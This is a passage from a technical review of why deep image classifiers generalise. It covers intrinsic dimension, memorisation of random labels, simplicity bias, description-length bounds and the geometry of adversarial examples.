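This result is weaker than it looks, because test images easily fall inside the hull in so few dimensions. In an experiment by Balestriero and colleagues, 90 to 95% of test images were inside when only ten randomly chosen features were used. Bonnasse-Gahot used 16 compressed coordinates, which put only about half of the test images inside, and could therefore compare images inside the hull with those outside. Being inside the hull poorly predicted whether the network would label an image correctly. Distance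 to the nearest training image was a much better predictor, except for some of the weaker CIFAR-10 networks under some measures of distance.

Both sides agree that whether a new example lies inside the hull does not predict accuracy, and they mostly disagree about what to call extrapolation. Bonnasse-Gahot's result suggests that closeness to training examples matters more. But he measured closeness in the network's own features, which training has already arranged by class, so his result does not show that closeness in pixels explains generalisation.

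### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

The manifold hypothesis is the idea that natural data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. It is plausible for photographs because small changes in brightness or contrast turn one natural image into another.

To estimate the number of dimensions, researchers usually compare the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a surface with m dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to r^m. If m is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so the nearest neighbours are all at similar distances. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, use this estimate for an image x:

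m(x) = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T_1) + … + ln(T_k/T_(k−1))]

T_j is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours. With k = 2, if the nearest neighbour is at distance 10 and the second is at 10.5, the estimate m(x) is 1/ln(1.05), or about 20. If the second were at 20 instead, the estimate would be 1/ln(2), or about 1.4. An estimate from one image is very noisy, so the researchers average 1/m(x) over many images and then invert the average.

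They obtained these estimates with 3 to 20 neighbours:

| Dataset | Dimensions of the input space | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

Salvatore and colleagues estimated about 20 for a single CIFAR-10 class, which is in the same range. However, estimates vary widely between methods. Pope and colleagues tried three other methods on CIFAR-10 and got 7, 11 and 96.

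They tested their preferred method of estimating dimension on pictures of dogs generated by BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 numbers into an image. When they let only 10 of the numbers vary, the pictures could have at most 10 dimensions, and the estimates were close to 10. With ten neighbours, the estimate was 32 both when 64 numbers varied and when all 128 did. They also added random noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10 images, which made the true dimension at least 2,560, but the estimates were between 136 and 197.

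The method can therefore miss most of the dimensions when there are many. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) show that this error grows sharply with the true dimension. They also prove that the intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor, which is true of nearly all standard layers. But estimates from real networks rise in the early layers, so they cannot follow the true dimension even approximately.

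This proof concerns features inside networks and does not overturn the ranking of datasets in the table. But it is a reason to treat 20 as a rough figure for CIFAR-10 that may well be too low. For text, Schulte and Rügamer note that the strict definition gives zero, because a finite vocabulary allows only separate points.

### Dimension and the number of examples

If intrinsic dimension matters for generalisation, datasets with a higher intrinsic dimension should need more training examples. Pope and colleagues tested this with 32 × 32 pixel images of basenji and beagle dogs generated by BigGAN. They made four datasets by varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's input numbers. They trained ResNet-18 networks on training sets of increasing size from each dataset until the networks fit the training data exactly, then measured the error on 1,700 test images. The networks needed more examples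 to reach a given error when more input numbers varied.

They then kept 128 varying numbers and increased the size of the images from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels. This multiplied the number of input dimensions by 256 but had little or no effect on the number of examples needed. Enlarging the images adds pixels but no new ways for the images to differ, so the number of examples needed seems to depend on the variation in the data rather than the size of the input space.

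The number of examples needed also generally increased with the estimated dimension on real datasets, tested with pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). However, the order of the datasets sometimes changed when training sets were small, and the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was smaller than their dimensions would suggest. Adding high-dimensional noise to CIFAR-10 images increased the number of examples needed too, but the noise also hides the objects, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of dimension.

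### One manifold or several

*Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposes that images lie on several separate surfaces with different dimensions, roughly one per class. A single smooth surface would have the same dimension everywhere, which is unlikely for images because some classes vary in more ways than others, as a handwritten 8 does compared with a 1.

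One test of whether the surfaces are separate uses networks that turn random noise into images. Such a network is continuous and starts from a connected cloud of noise, so it can only produce a connected set of images. If the real images form several pieces, the network must also produce some images in the gaps to cover them all. The experiment compared one generator for a whole dataset with a set of generators, one for each class, that used the same amount of computation. The score measured how much the statistics of the generated images differed from those of real ones, so lower is better. Separate generators lowered the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the images into random groups instead made the scores worse.

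The evidence for gaps is indirect. A generator for one class may do better because the images in that class are more alike, even if the classes touch. On CIFAR-100, separate generators did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to the small number of images in each class. They also acknowledge that some classes may overlap, such as 1s and 7s in MNIST, and that the dimension could vary within a single piece.

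The evidence that dimension varies between classes is more direct. Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class and found a wide range within every dataset they measured except SVHN. On CIFAR-100, networks tended to be less accurate on classes with higher estimates, but the correlations were only −0.24 to −0.27, so dimension accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

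If natural images of cats and trucks lay in separate pieces of the input space, a classifier's task would be easier, because a boundary could run anywhere through the gap between them without causing an error on a natural image. The classifier would still have to label all of each piece correctly, including the parts far from any training example.

### How much data closeness would require

Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, note that learning an arbitrary function takes roughly (L/ε)^N examples, where L is the function's maximum steepness, ε is the permitted error and N is the number of dimensions. ImageNet pictures at the resolution they consider have about 195,000 dimensions, so no dataset could be large enough. They reason informally that good accuracy is possible only if real data occupy a thin, low-dimensional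 part of the space, and that this resolves the difficulty.

The low intrinsic dimension of images seems to solve only part of the problem of covering the input space with training examples. If CIFAR-10 images have 20 intrinsic dimensions and each is divided into ten intervals, there are 10^20 cells. The 50,000 training images can occupy at most one cell in 2 quadrillion. To have one image in every cell, each dimension could be divided into only about 1.7 intervals, since 1.7^20 is roughly 50,000.

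Adding training images only slowly reduces the distance from a new image to the nearest training image. If n examples are spread evenly over a surface with m dimensions, the typical distance from a new example to the nearest old one is proportional to n^(−1/m). Halving this distance therefore takes 2^m times as many examples. With 20 dimensions, the factor is 2^20, or about a million, so CIFAR-10 would need about 52 billion training images. Doubling the training set would shorten the distance by only 3.4%. Pope and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 has between 13 and 26 dimensions, which gives a factor between about 8,000 and 67 million.

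Real images are spread unevenly, and crowded parts of the surface need fewer examples. Bortolussi and Sanguinetti's formula also covers the worst function of a given steepness, but real categories may be much simpler. A learner could then learn them from far fewer examples, provided it is biased towards the right kind of simple division, which is the subject of the next section.

### Nearest neighbours in pixels

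The accuracy of a nearest neighbour classifier shows how well closeness in pixels alone predicts an image's class. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labels roughly 35 to 40% of test images correctly, depending on how it measures distance. Guessing would give 10%, so closeness in pixels carries some information about the class. But the ResNet-18 of Somepalli and colleagues, trained on the same dataset, reached 95.3%, and Pope and colleagues list 99.37% as the best result at the time of their study. Most of the test images that a good network labels correctly therefore have a nearest training image from the wrong class.

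Closeness to a class predicts the label much better for handwritten digits. Yousefzadeh cites an earlier experiment that described each MNIST image by 100 wavelet coefficients and compared its distances to the convex hulls of the ten classes, which predicted the right label for more than 98.5% of test images. Unlike photographs, MNIST digits are centred, similar in size and on a plain background, so the distance between two images depends mostly on the shapes of the digits.

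Being close to a training image in pixel distance also doesn't guarantee that a new image will get the same label. Yousefzadeh found that the two closest training images in CIFAR-10 are 2.7 apart, about ten times the distance at which Paiton and colleagues could change nearly every label given by an ordinary ResNet-50.

*Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022), a short account of work in progress, reports that two images can be close in pixels but far apart in a trained ResNet's 64 features, and vice versa. This fits with Bonnasse-Gahot's finding that closeness in features predicts correct labels. The experiments with artificial dogs show that a network can learn from fewer examples when images vary in fewer ways, so the structure of natural images helps make generalisation possible. But the network still has to learn which of those variations matter for the label, and pixel distances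 between images do not show this.

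## Why training picks regions that generalise

There are 10^10,000 ways to label CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and a classifier that fits all 50,000 training images perfectly could produce any of them. Only about 10^2,364 of these labellings are correct for at least 90% of the test images. A procedure that picked a labelling at random would almost never reach 90% accuracy, but trained networks routinely do.

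Networks are also flexible enough to fit the training data with divisions that don't generalise. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs for n points in d dimensions. The construction projects the points onto a line and gives each point its own ReLU unit, which switches on just before that point. The output at the first point then depends on one unit, the output at the second on two, and so on, so one can solve for the output weights in turn. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, this takes 123,072 weights, so a network of that size could label every training image correctly and every test image wrongly.

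### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained several standard networks on them, using the same settings as for the true labels. The table shows the results without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights). With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set.

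| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

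Random labels have no connection with the images, so accuracy on new images could only be about 10%. Surprisingly, training still succeeded and took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception fitted 95.2% of about 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes, although nobody had adjusted its settings for the task. Networks even fitted labels for images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, they still fitted the whole training set, and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes similar results for most, if not all, designs with more weights than training examples.

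The experiment shows that these networks can memorise their entire training set, so limited capacity cannot explain why the same networks generalise when trained on true labels.

### Uniform convergence

Classical learning theory guarantees generalisation by limiting the set of classifiers that training can choose from. This set, H, has the uniform convergence property if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ above zero, some number of training examples is enough to ensure, whatever the source D, that

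P[ |L_S(h) − L_D(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H ] ≥ 1 − δ

The words "for every h" matter because training chooses a classifier after seeing the examples. If H contains many bad classifiers, one of them may fit the training set by luck, and training may pick it. When H contains M classifiers, the inequality holds with

ε = √((ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

For infinite sets, the VC dimension replaces the count as the measure of capacity. It is the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With two classes, H has uniform convergence exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

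This guarantee must hold for every source, including one that pairs photographs with random labels. On such a source, the Inception network had a training error of 0 and a true risk of 0.9, so with 50,000 examples ε cannot be smaller than about 0.9. The same ε applies to photographs with true labels, where it is too loose to be useful. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that counting only the classifiers SGD reaches does not help, because SGD reached the network that fits random labels.

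They add a simpler argument for data with noisy labels. If even the best possible classifier is wrong on a share q of new examples, a network with no training errors has a generalisation gap of at least q. No valid bound on the gap can be smaller than q, however much training data there is. The network may still be about as accurate on new examples as the noise allows, but uniform convergence cannot explain why.

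### No free lunch

Some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Suppose that there are C classes and that every function f from inputs to labels is equally likely to be the true one. For any learning algorithm A, any training set S and any input x outside S,

average over all f that agree with S of P[A(S)(x) ≠ f(x)] = 1 − 1/C

The training labels carry no information about f(x), so any label the algorithm gives x is correct for exactly one in C of the remaining functions. With ten classes, a ResNet, a nearest neighbour classifier and an algorithm that ignores the training set all have an average error of 90% on new inputs over these functions. This is one form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that an algorithm that does better than chance on some problems must do worse on others.

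Networks succeed on photographs because their inductive bias suits photographs. The bias could come from the architecture, the way weights translate into functions, gradient descent or data augmentation.

### Architecture

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a training step that strengthens its response to a cat's ear in one corner also strengthens it everywhere else. A fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn to detect the ear separately in each place.

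The random-label study allows a fairly direct test of this bias. The three-layer fully connected network had slightly more weights than Inception and also fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was 33 points lower. The comparison is imperfect because Inception trained with a higher learning rate and used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Without batch normalisation, Inception's test accuracy was still 82%.

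Zhang and colleagues also report an experiment that separates the effect of the architecture from that of training the filters. A kernel method, which compares new inputs with the training examples, labelled 54% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly from the raw pixels. Its accuracy rose to 83% when it used the outputs of a convolutional network with 32,000 randomly chosen filters. Small, shared filters are therefore useful even without training.

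Architecture cannot be the whole explanation, since Inception also fitted random labels and noise. The right structure may not even need to be built in. Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites measurements of how consistently a network's internal responses shift when the image shifts. After training, vision transformers could be more consistent than convolutional networks, although only the convolutional design is meant to enforce this consistency.

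### Simple functions among random weights

Many different settings of the weights produce the same classifier. If simple classifiers correspond to more settings than complicated ones, even randomly chosen weights are more likely to produce a simple classifier.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) describes a test on a network small enough for researchers to count the functions it produced. The network had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew the weights at random many times and counted how often each function appeared.

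*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports a similar experiment with 10^8 draws. Some functions appeared far more often than others, although even one repeat would have been almost impossible if all functions were equally likely. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is an estimate of its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If all functions were equally likely, a randomly drawn one would almost always be complex.

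The bias towards simple functions depends on the size of the weights. When the standard deviation of the weights was eight times as large, the networks mostly computed complex functions. The bias also helps only if the true function is simple, and the 2018 network generalised poorly when it was not.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, analyse a learner that picks at random from all the weight settings that fit the training set. A simplified version of the argument has three steps:

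1. A network with a true risk above ε fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn).
2. On average, the bad networks that fit the training set therefore fill less than a share e^(−εn) of all weight settings.
3. If good networks fill a share v, they greatly outnumber the bad ones among the exact fits once εn is well above ln(1/v). The share v can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink with n.

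The difficult part is showing that v is large enough. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d gives the right answers. A larger network of width W and depth D can contain a copy of it, and most of the other weights can then take almost any value, as long as the connections leading into the copy stay close to zero. Madhow and Wang proved that the error of the random learner is at most on the order of wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and a factor that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The large network has about W²D weights, so the bound grows much more slowly with width than the number of weights does. Similar results hold when some labels are wrong.

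Earlier proofs of this kind for deep networks required the weights to take only a limited set of values. The new proof covers continuous weights, but its factor for the number of inputs makes it unlikely to give a useful figure for photographs. It also assumes that a small network can explain the data.

### Gradient descent

Gradient descent does not pick at random from the networks that fit. This is easiest to see in a linear model, whose output is w·x, with more input dimensions than training examples. Each SGD step adds a multiple of one training example to the weights w. If w starts at zero, it always remains a weighted sum of the training examples. Any other exact fit has the form w + u, where u is perpendicular to all the training examples, so that

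‖w + u‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖u‖²

SGD therefore finds the exact fit with the smallest weights. Zhang and colleagues found that such a solution misclassified only 1.2% of MNIST test images. But small weights did not reliably predict low error. When they first converted the images into wavelet coefficients, the error halved to 0.6%, even though the length of the weight vector w rose from about 220 to 390.

To isolate the effect of gradient descent in actual networks, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compares it with random guessing. Peleg and Hein drew the weights of a small convolutional network at random until it correctly labelled 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. They collected 2,000 such networks and trained another 2,000 with SGD. The random networks had an average test accuracy of 82.8%, well above the 50% expected from chance, while the SGD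 networks reached 96.3%.

Chiang and colleagues had earlier found little difference between the two methods. Peleg and Hein trace this to the starting weights, which were between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large class scores, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, and SGD then hardly moves the boundary any further from them. With these starting weights, SGD reached only 83.6%. Wilson cites their study as evidence that good generalisation does not need the bias of SGD, but Peleg and Hein's explanation weakens that evidence.

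Sixteen images are a very small training set, and guessing quickly becomes impossible with more. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, therefore estimated the result of random sampling with a method from statistical physics. A random walk moves through networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, usually flipping between three and nine weights at a time. The program makes the walk less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The strength of the correction needed to even out the visits shows how many networks have each combination. The table gives the test accuracy of the smallest of their three designs:

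| Dataset | Training images | Random exact fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the training set grows. This would reconcile the results for 16 images with a study of larger training sets, in which typical networks that fit the training data exactly often did about as well as those trained by SGD. But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both accuracies rise. With 30 MNIST images, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the networks trained by gradient descent,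 and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so it is too early to conclude from the two datasets that gradient descent's advantage disappears with more data.

### Whether training erases the starting weights

A bias among random weights matters less if the trained network no longer depends on its starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the starting weights in a nine-layer ResNet and measured how much the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, even though every network had fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 made almost no difference.

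The starting scale mattered much less with the optimisers Adam, AdamW and Muon, which rescale each step. Test accuracy varied by only 4 to 5 points. With well-tuned SGD, which used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, accuracy was 94.2% at every starting scale. Das and colleagues conclude that the bias of a trained network depends on the whole training procedure, which can preserve or erase the bias of the initial random network.

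Their experiment tests only the scale of the starting weights. The networks also used batch normalisation, which largely cancels the effect of that scale on the output, so larger starting weights probably did harm by making each training step smaller relative to the weights, not by making the initial function more complex. Other effects of the starting weights can remain after good training. When the ResNet-18 networks of Somepalli and colleagues started from different random weights, they assigned different classes to about 16% of the points between images.

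### Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds knowledge that the original training set does not contain. For example, an engineer can add shifted, cropped or slightly darker copies of a cat photograph, all labelled "cat", because these changes do not affect the class. The boundary then has to keep all the copies inside the "cat" region.

On ImageNet, augmentation alone raised the test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' Inception network from 59.8% to 73.0%, and weight decay alone raised it to 67.2%. On CIFAR-10, random cropping raised the accuracy of the smaller version from 85.8% to 89.3%. These gains are useful, but the ImageNet network reached 59.8% without augmentation, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so it must already have a suitable bias from another source.

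### A bound for short descriptions

Uniform convergence treats all the classifiers in a set alike. A different bound, which is also decades old, gives a stronger guarantee to classifiers with short descriptions. Its proof starts with a single classifier h that someone has chosen before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values,

P[ L_D(h) ≥ L_S(h) + t ] ≤ e^(−2nt²)

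Training chooses h after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover all possible classifiers at once. Suppose a fixed language describes each classifier as a string of bits, and no complete description is the beginning of another. If K(h) is the number of bits for h, the sum of 2^(−K(h)) over all classifiers is then at most 1. Now give each classifier its own t, chosen so that e^(−2nt²) = δ·2^(−K(h)). The probabilities of failure add up to at most δ. Solving for t shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier satisfies

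L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000. With δ = 0.05 and a description of 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, true risk is at most about 0.24 above the training error. With a million bits, the last term is 2.6, so the bound gives no information, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The term reaches 1 at about 144,000 bits. The weights of the small Inception network take up 53 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, so the bound is useful only for networks that researchers can compress heavily. Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network with millions of weights enough for a related bound to guarantee, with at least 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

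If a classifier makes no training errors, the same reasoning gives a stronger bound without the square root:

L_D(h) ≤ (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For 8,000 bits, this is 0.11. The argument about random weights is closely similar, with ln(1/v) in place of K(h) ln 2, where v is the share of all weight settings that give good networks. Being common among random weights therefore has the same effect as having a short description.

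The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones, whereas uniform convergence gives the same value for both. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a classifier that reproduces them all almost never has a shorter description. At that length, the last term in the first version of the bound is 1.07, so the bound gives no guarantee. With true labels, the description can be much shorter, so the bound can be lower.

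### The dispute over Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Wilson argues that it accounts for the success of neural networks, including their ability to fit noise and the second fall in error in double descent. He compares a network to a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each successive power of x. The polynomial fits a simple curve mainly with low powers, but it can also fit pure noise because high powers remain available when the data require them. Wilson calls this preference for low powers a soft inductive bias, because it ranks the possible solutions without excluding any. In his view, neural networks similarly prefer solutions with short descriptions, larger networks often do so more strongly, and the description-length bound explains why this preference helps them generalise.

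Sterkenburg and colleagues object that uniform convergence links good generalisation to the simplicity of a set of classifiers, whereas the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of a single classifier. They know of no theorem that links a single classifier's simplicity to good generalisation without a further assumption about the problem. A set can have low capacity even if each of its members is complicated, and a set defined by a simple formula can have unlimited capacity. The curves sin(αx) have infinite VC dimension, although α is their only adjustable number.

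The description-length bound is not exactly the theorem reported to be missing, because K(h) depends on the language used to describe the classifier as well as on the classifier itself. Suppose someone trains a network on random labels and then invents a language in which its description is the single bit 1. With that language, the bound would limit the network's true risk to 0.6%, although its actual error is 90%. The proof excludes this case because it requires the language to be fixed before anyone sees the data.

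The bound is valid when the language is fixed in advance, because at most 2^K classifiers can have descriptions of K bits, and so few candidates are unlikely to include a bad one that fits 50,000 labels by luck. This supports Sterkenburg and colleagues, since the guarantee comes from the small number of candidates, not from their simplicity. The bound would hold even if the language gave its shortest descriptions to bizarre classifiers. Whether the candidates include one that fits photographs depends on the language, so choosing a language amounts to an assumption about the world.

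Wilson replies that the choice of language hardly matters. A compiler can translate between any two general-purpose programming languages, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions differ by at most the length of the compiler. He estimates that the compiler takes up no more than a few kilobytes, whereas datasets can run to terabytes. The reply is convincing for very large training sets but not for CIFAR-10, where one extra kilobyte can raise the bound from almost zero to 0.24. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, an extra kilobyte adds at most 0.05.

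The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wilson accepts that real data must favour short descriptions, and Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the compression bounds are valid and informative for some networks. Researchers can measure how short a network's description is by compressing the trained network in a language fixed beforehand. If the description is short, the bound gives a good reason to expect the network to do well on new examples from the same source. The bound does not explain why labelled photographs allow such a short description when almost no random labelling of the same images does.

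Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible reasons. The world may be simple, though they find this too general to explain much. People may produce simple patterns by how they collect and sort data. Or particular kinds of data may have a structure that suits neural networks, as the statistics of natural images do in one recent account. They also cite evidence that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Even on images, a simple rule can fit the training set by using a misleading feature, as a later section describes.

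## Boundaries close to correctly classified examples

Good generalisation does not require a wide margin. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Paiton and colleagues measured is highly accurate, although an invisible change to nearly any image can alter the label the network assigns. Test accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary natural images fall. The margin is the distance to the boundary in the direction where it is closest, and natural images may never vary in that direction of the 3,072-dimensional input space.

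### Small changes that add up

Suppose a two-class classifier computes one linear score,

f(x) = w_1·x_1 + … + w_D·x_D + b

and picks the first class if the score is positive. Now change every pixel value by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change pushes the score up, so the total rise is

ε · (|w_1| + … + |w_D|)

If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only

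ε · √(w_1² + … + w_D²)

With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the aligned change raises the score by 0.96, and a random one moves it by about 0.017. The aligned change therefore moves an image with a score of −0.9 into the other class, while a random one hardly affects its score, although both change every pixel value by the same amount. The ratio of the two effects is √3,072, or about 55. For an ImageNet photograph with weights of equal size, it would be 388, so the advantage of an aligned change grows with the size of the image.

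### What errors in noise imply

A flat boundary also links the margin to the error rate in random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add Gaussian noise to an image, which means an independent bell-curve random number with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If the boundary is at distance d, the share of noisy copies that cross it is

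μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below t. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the boundary is therefore 0.23 away.

The noise typically moves the image a distance of σ·√D, which is 5.54 for CIFAR-10, about 24 times the distance to the boundary. In three dimensions the same noise would typically move it only 0.17, less than the distance to the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, a 1% error rate on visibly grainy images goes with a boundary so close that a change too small to see can reach it. For a flat boundary to be at a distance of 1, the error rate at the same noise level would have to fall to about one in 10^23.

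Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on trained networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified and compared it with the distance to the nearest error they could find. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, this distance was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. An adversarially trained MNIST network did not fit the formula at all, because it was more robust to small worst-case changes but no more robust to noise.

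One example is an ImageNet photograph of a panda. With noise of σ = 0.08, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula then gives a distance of 0.246 to the poodle region, and a search found it at 0.189. But a search that allowed any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024, so a calculation from one class's errors can miss a much closer boundary with another class.

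The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, does not assume a flat boundary, but it applies to the noisy copies of an image instead of the image itself. If noisy copies fall into the set of errors with probability μ (below one half), then at least half of them lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the set. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no curved or folded boundary with the same error rate could keep noisy copies further from errors. Ford and colleagues found that five trained networks were already close to the limit. The theorem does not rule out the original image being further from errors than its noisy copies are.

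In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved a related bound for clean data, in which the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error. The proof covers only a simple artificial dataset, which Bortolussi and Sanguinetti describe as two concentric spheres.

Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close to correctly classified images as one should expect, given how networks perform on noisy images. This leaves open why networks have difficulty with grainy images that people read easily. Training on noisy images does not eliminate the difficulty. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

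### Why random noise misses the boundary

If errors are so close, testing a network with random noise ought to reveal them. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show why it usually doesn't. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an image, and someone tries changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around it, with δ at least as large as ε. The probability that one of these changes crosses the boundary is at most

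½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(D/2)

Sutton and colleagues compared random and worst-case changes to images, using small convolutional networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes. Typical test accuracy was 95.8%. For about 90% of test images, a search found a small change that altered the network's label. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes from balls 2, 5 and 10 times as large as the change found by the search. The table compares their results with the formula's value for 3,072 dimensions.

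| Radius of the ball, relative to the alteration found | Most that a flat boundary allows, per random change | Images that got a wrong label at least once in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | about 10^−192 | 0.17% |
| 5 times | about 3 × 10^−28 | 2.57% |
| 10 times | about 10^−7 | 40.57% |

Random changes almost never altered the classification, even when they were five times as long as the shortest change that would. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where the images have far more dimensions, random changes ten times as long as the shortest one altered the classification of only 2.5% of the images.

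The CIFAR-10 networks still made many more errors than the formula allows. At ten times the length, 2,000 tries should succeed for at most 0.02% of images, but they succeeded for 41%. The alterations found may have been longer than the shortest possible ones. If the true distance were a third shorter, the chance of at least one success would be about 20%. The boundary may also be close in many directions, as Paiton and colleagues found, so that random noise can cross it in more than one way.

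Sutton and colleagues also give a model in which high accuracy and a nearby boundary occur together. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are only 0.1 apart, and a flat boundary runs midway between the centres. In two dimensions, the balls would be overlapping discs and the boundary would correctly label only 53% of the points. In 3,072 dimensions, their theorems guarantee at least 98.9%. In that many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to any flat cut through its centre, so a boundary 0.05 from each centre leaves nearly all of each ball on the correct side. For the same reason, at least 98.9% of the points lie within 0.1 of a misclassified point, although two random points from one ball are about 1.4 apart.

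The two groups disagree about whether training on noisy images helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to worst-case changes. In Sutton and colleagues' smaller networks, it made no significant difference to resistance and greatly reduced accuracy.

### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the oldest of the main explanations in 2014. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions of very many inputs, as in the sum at the start of this section.

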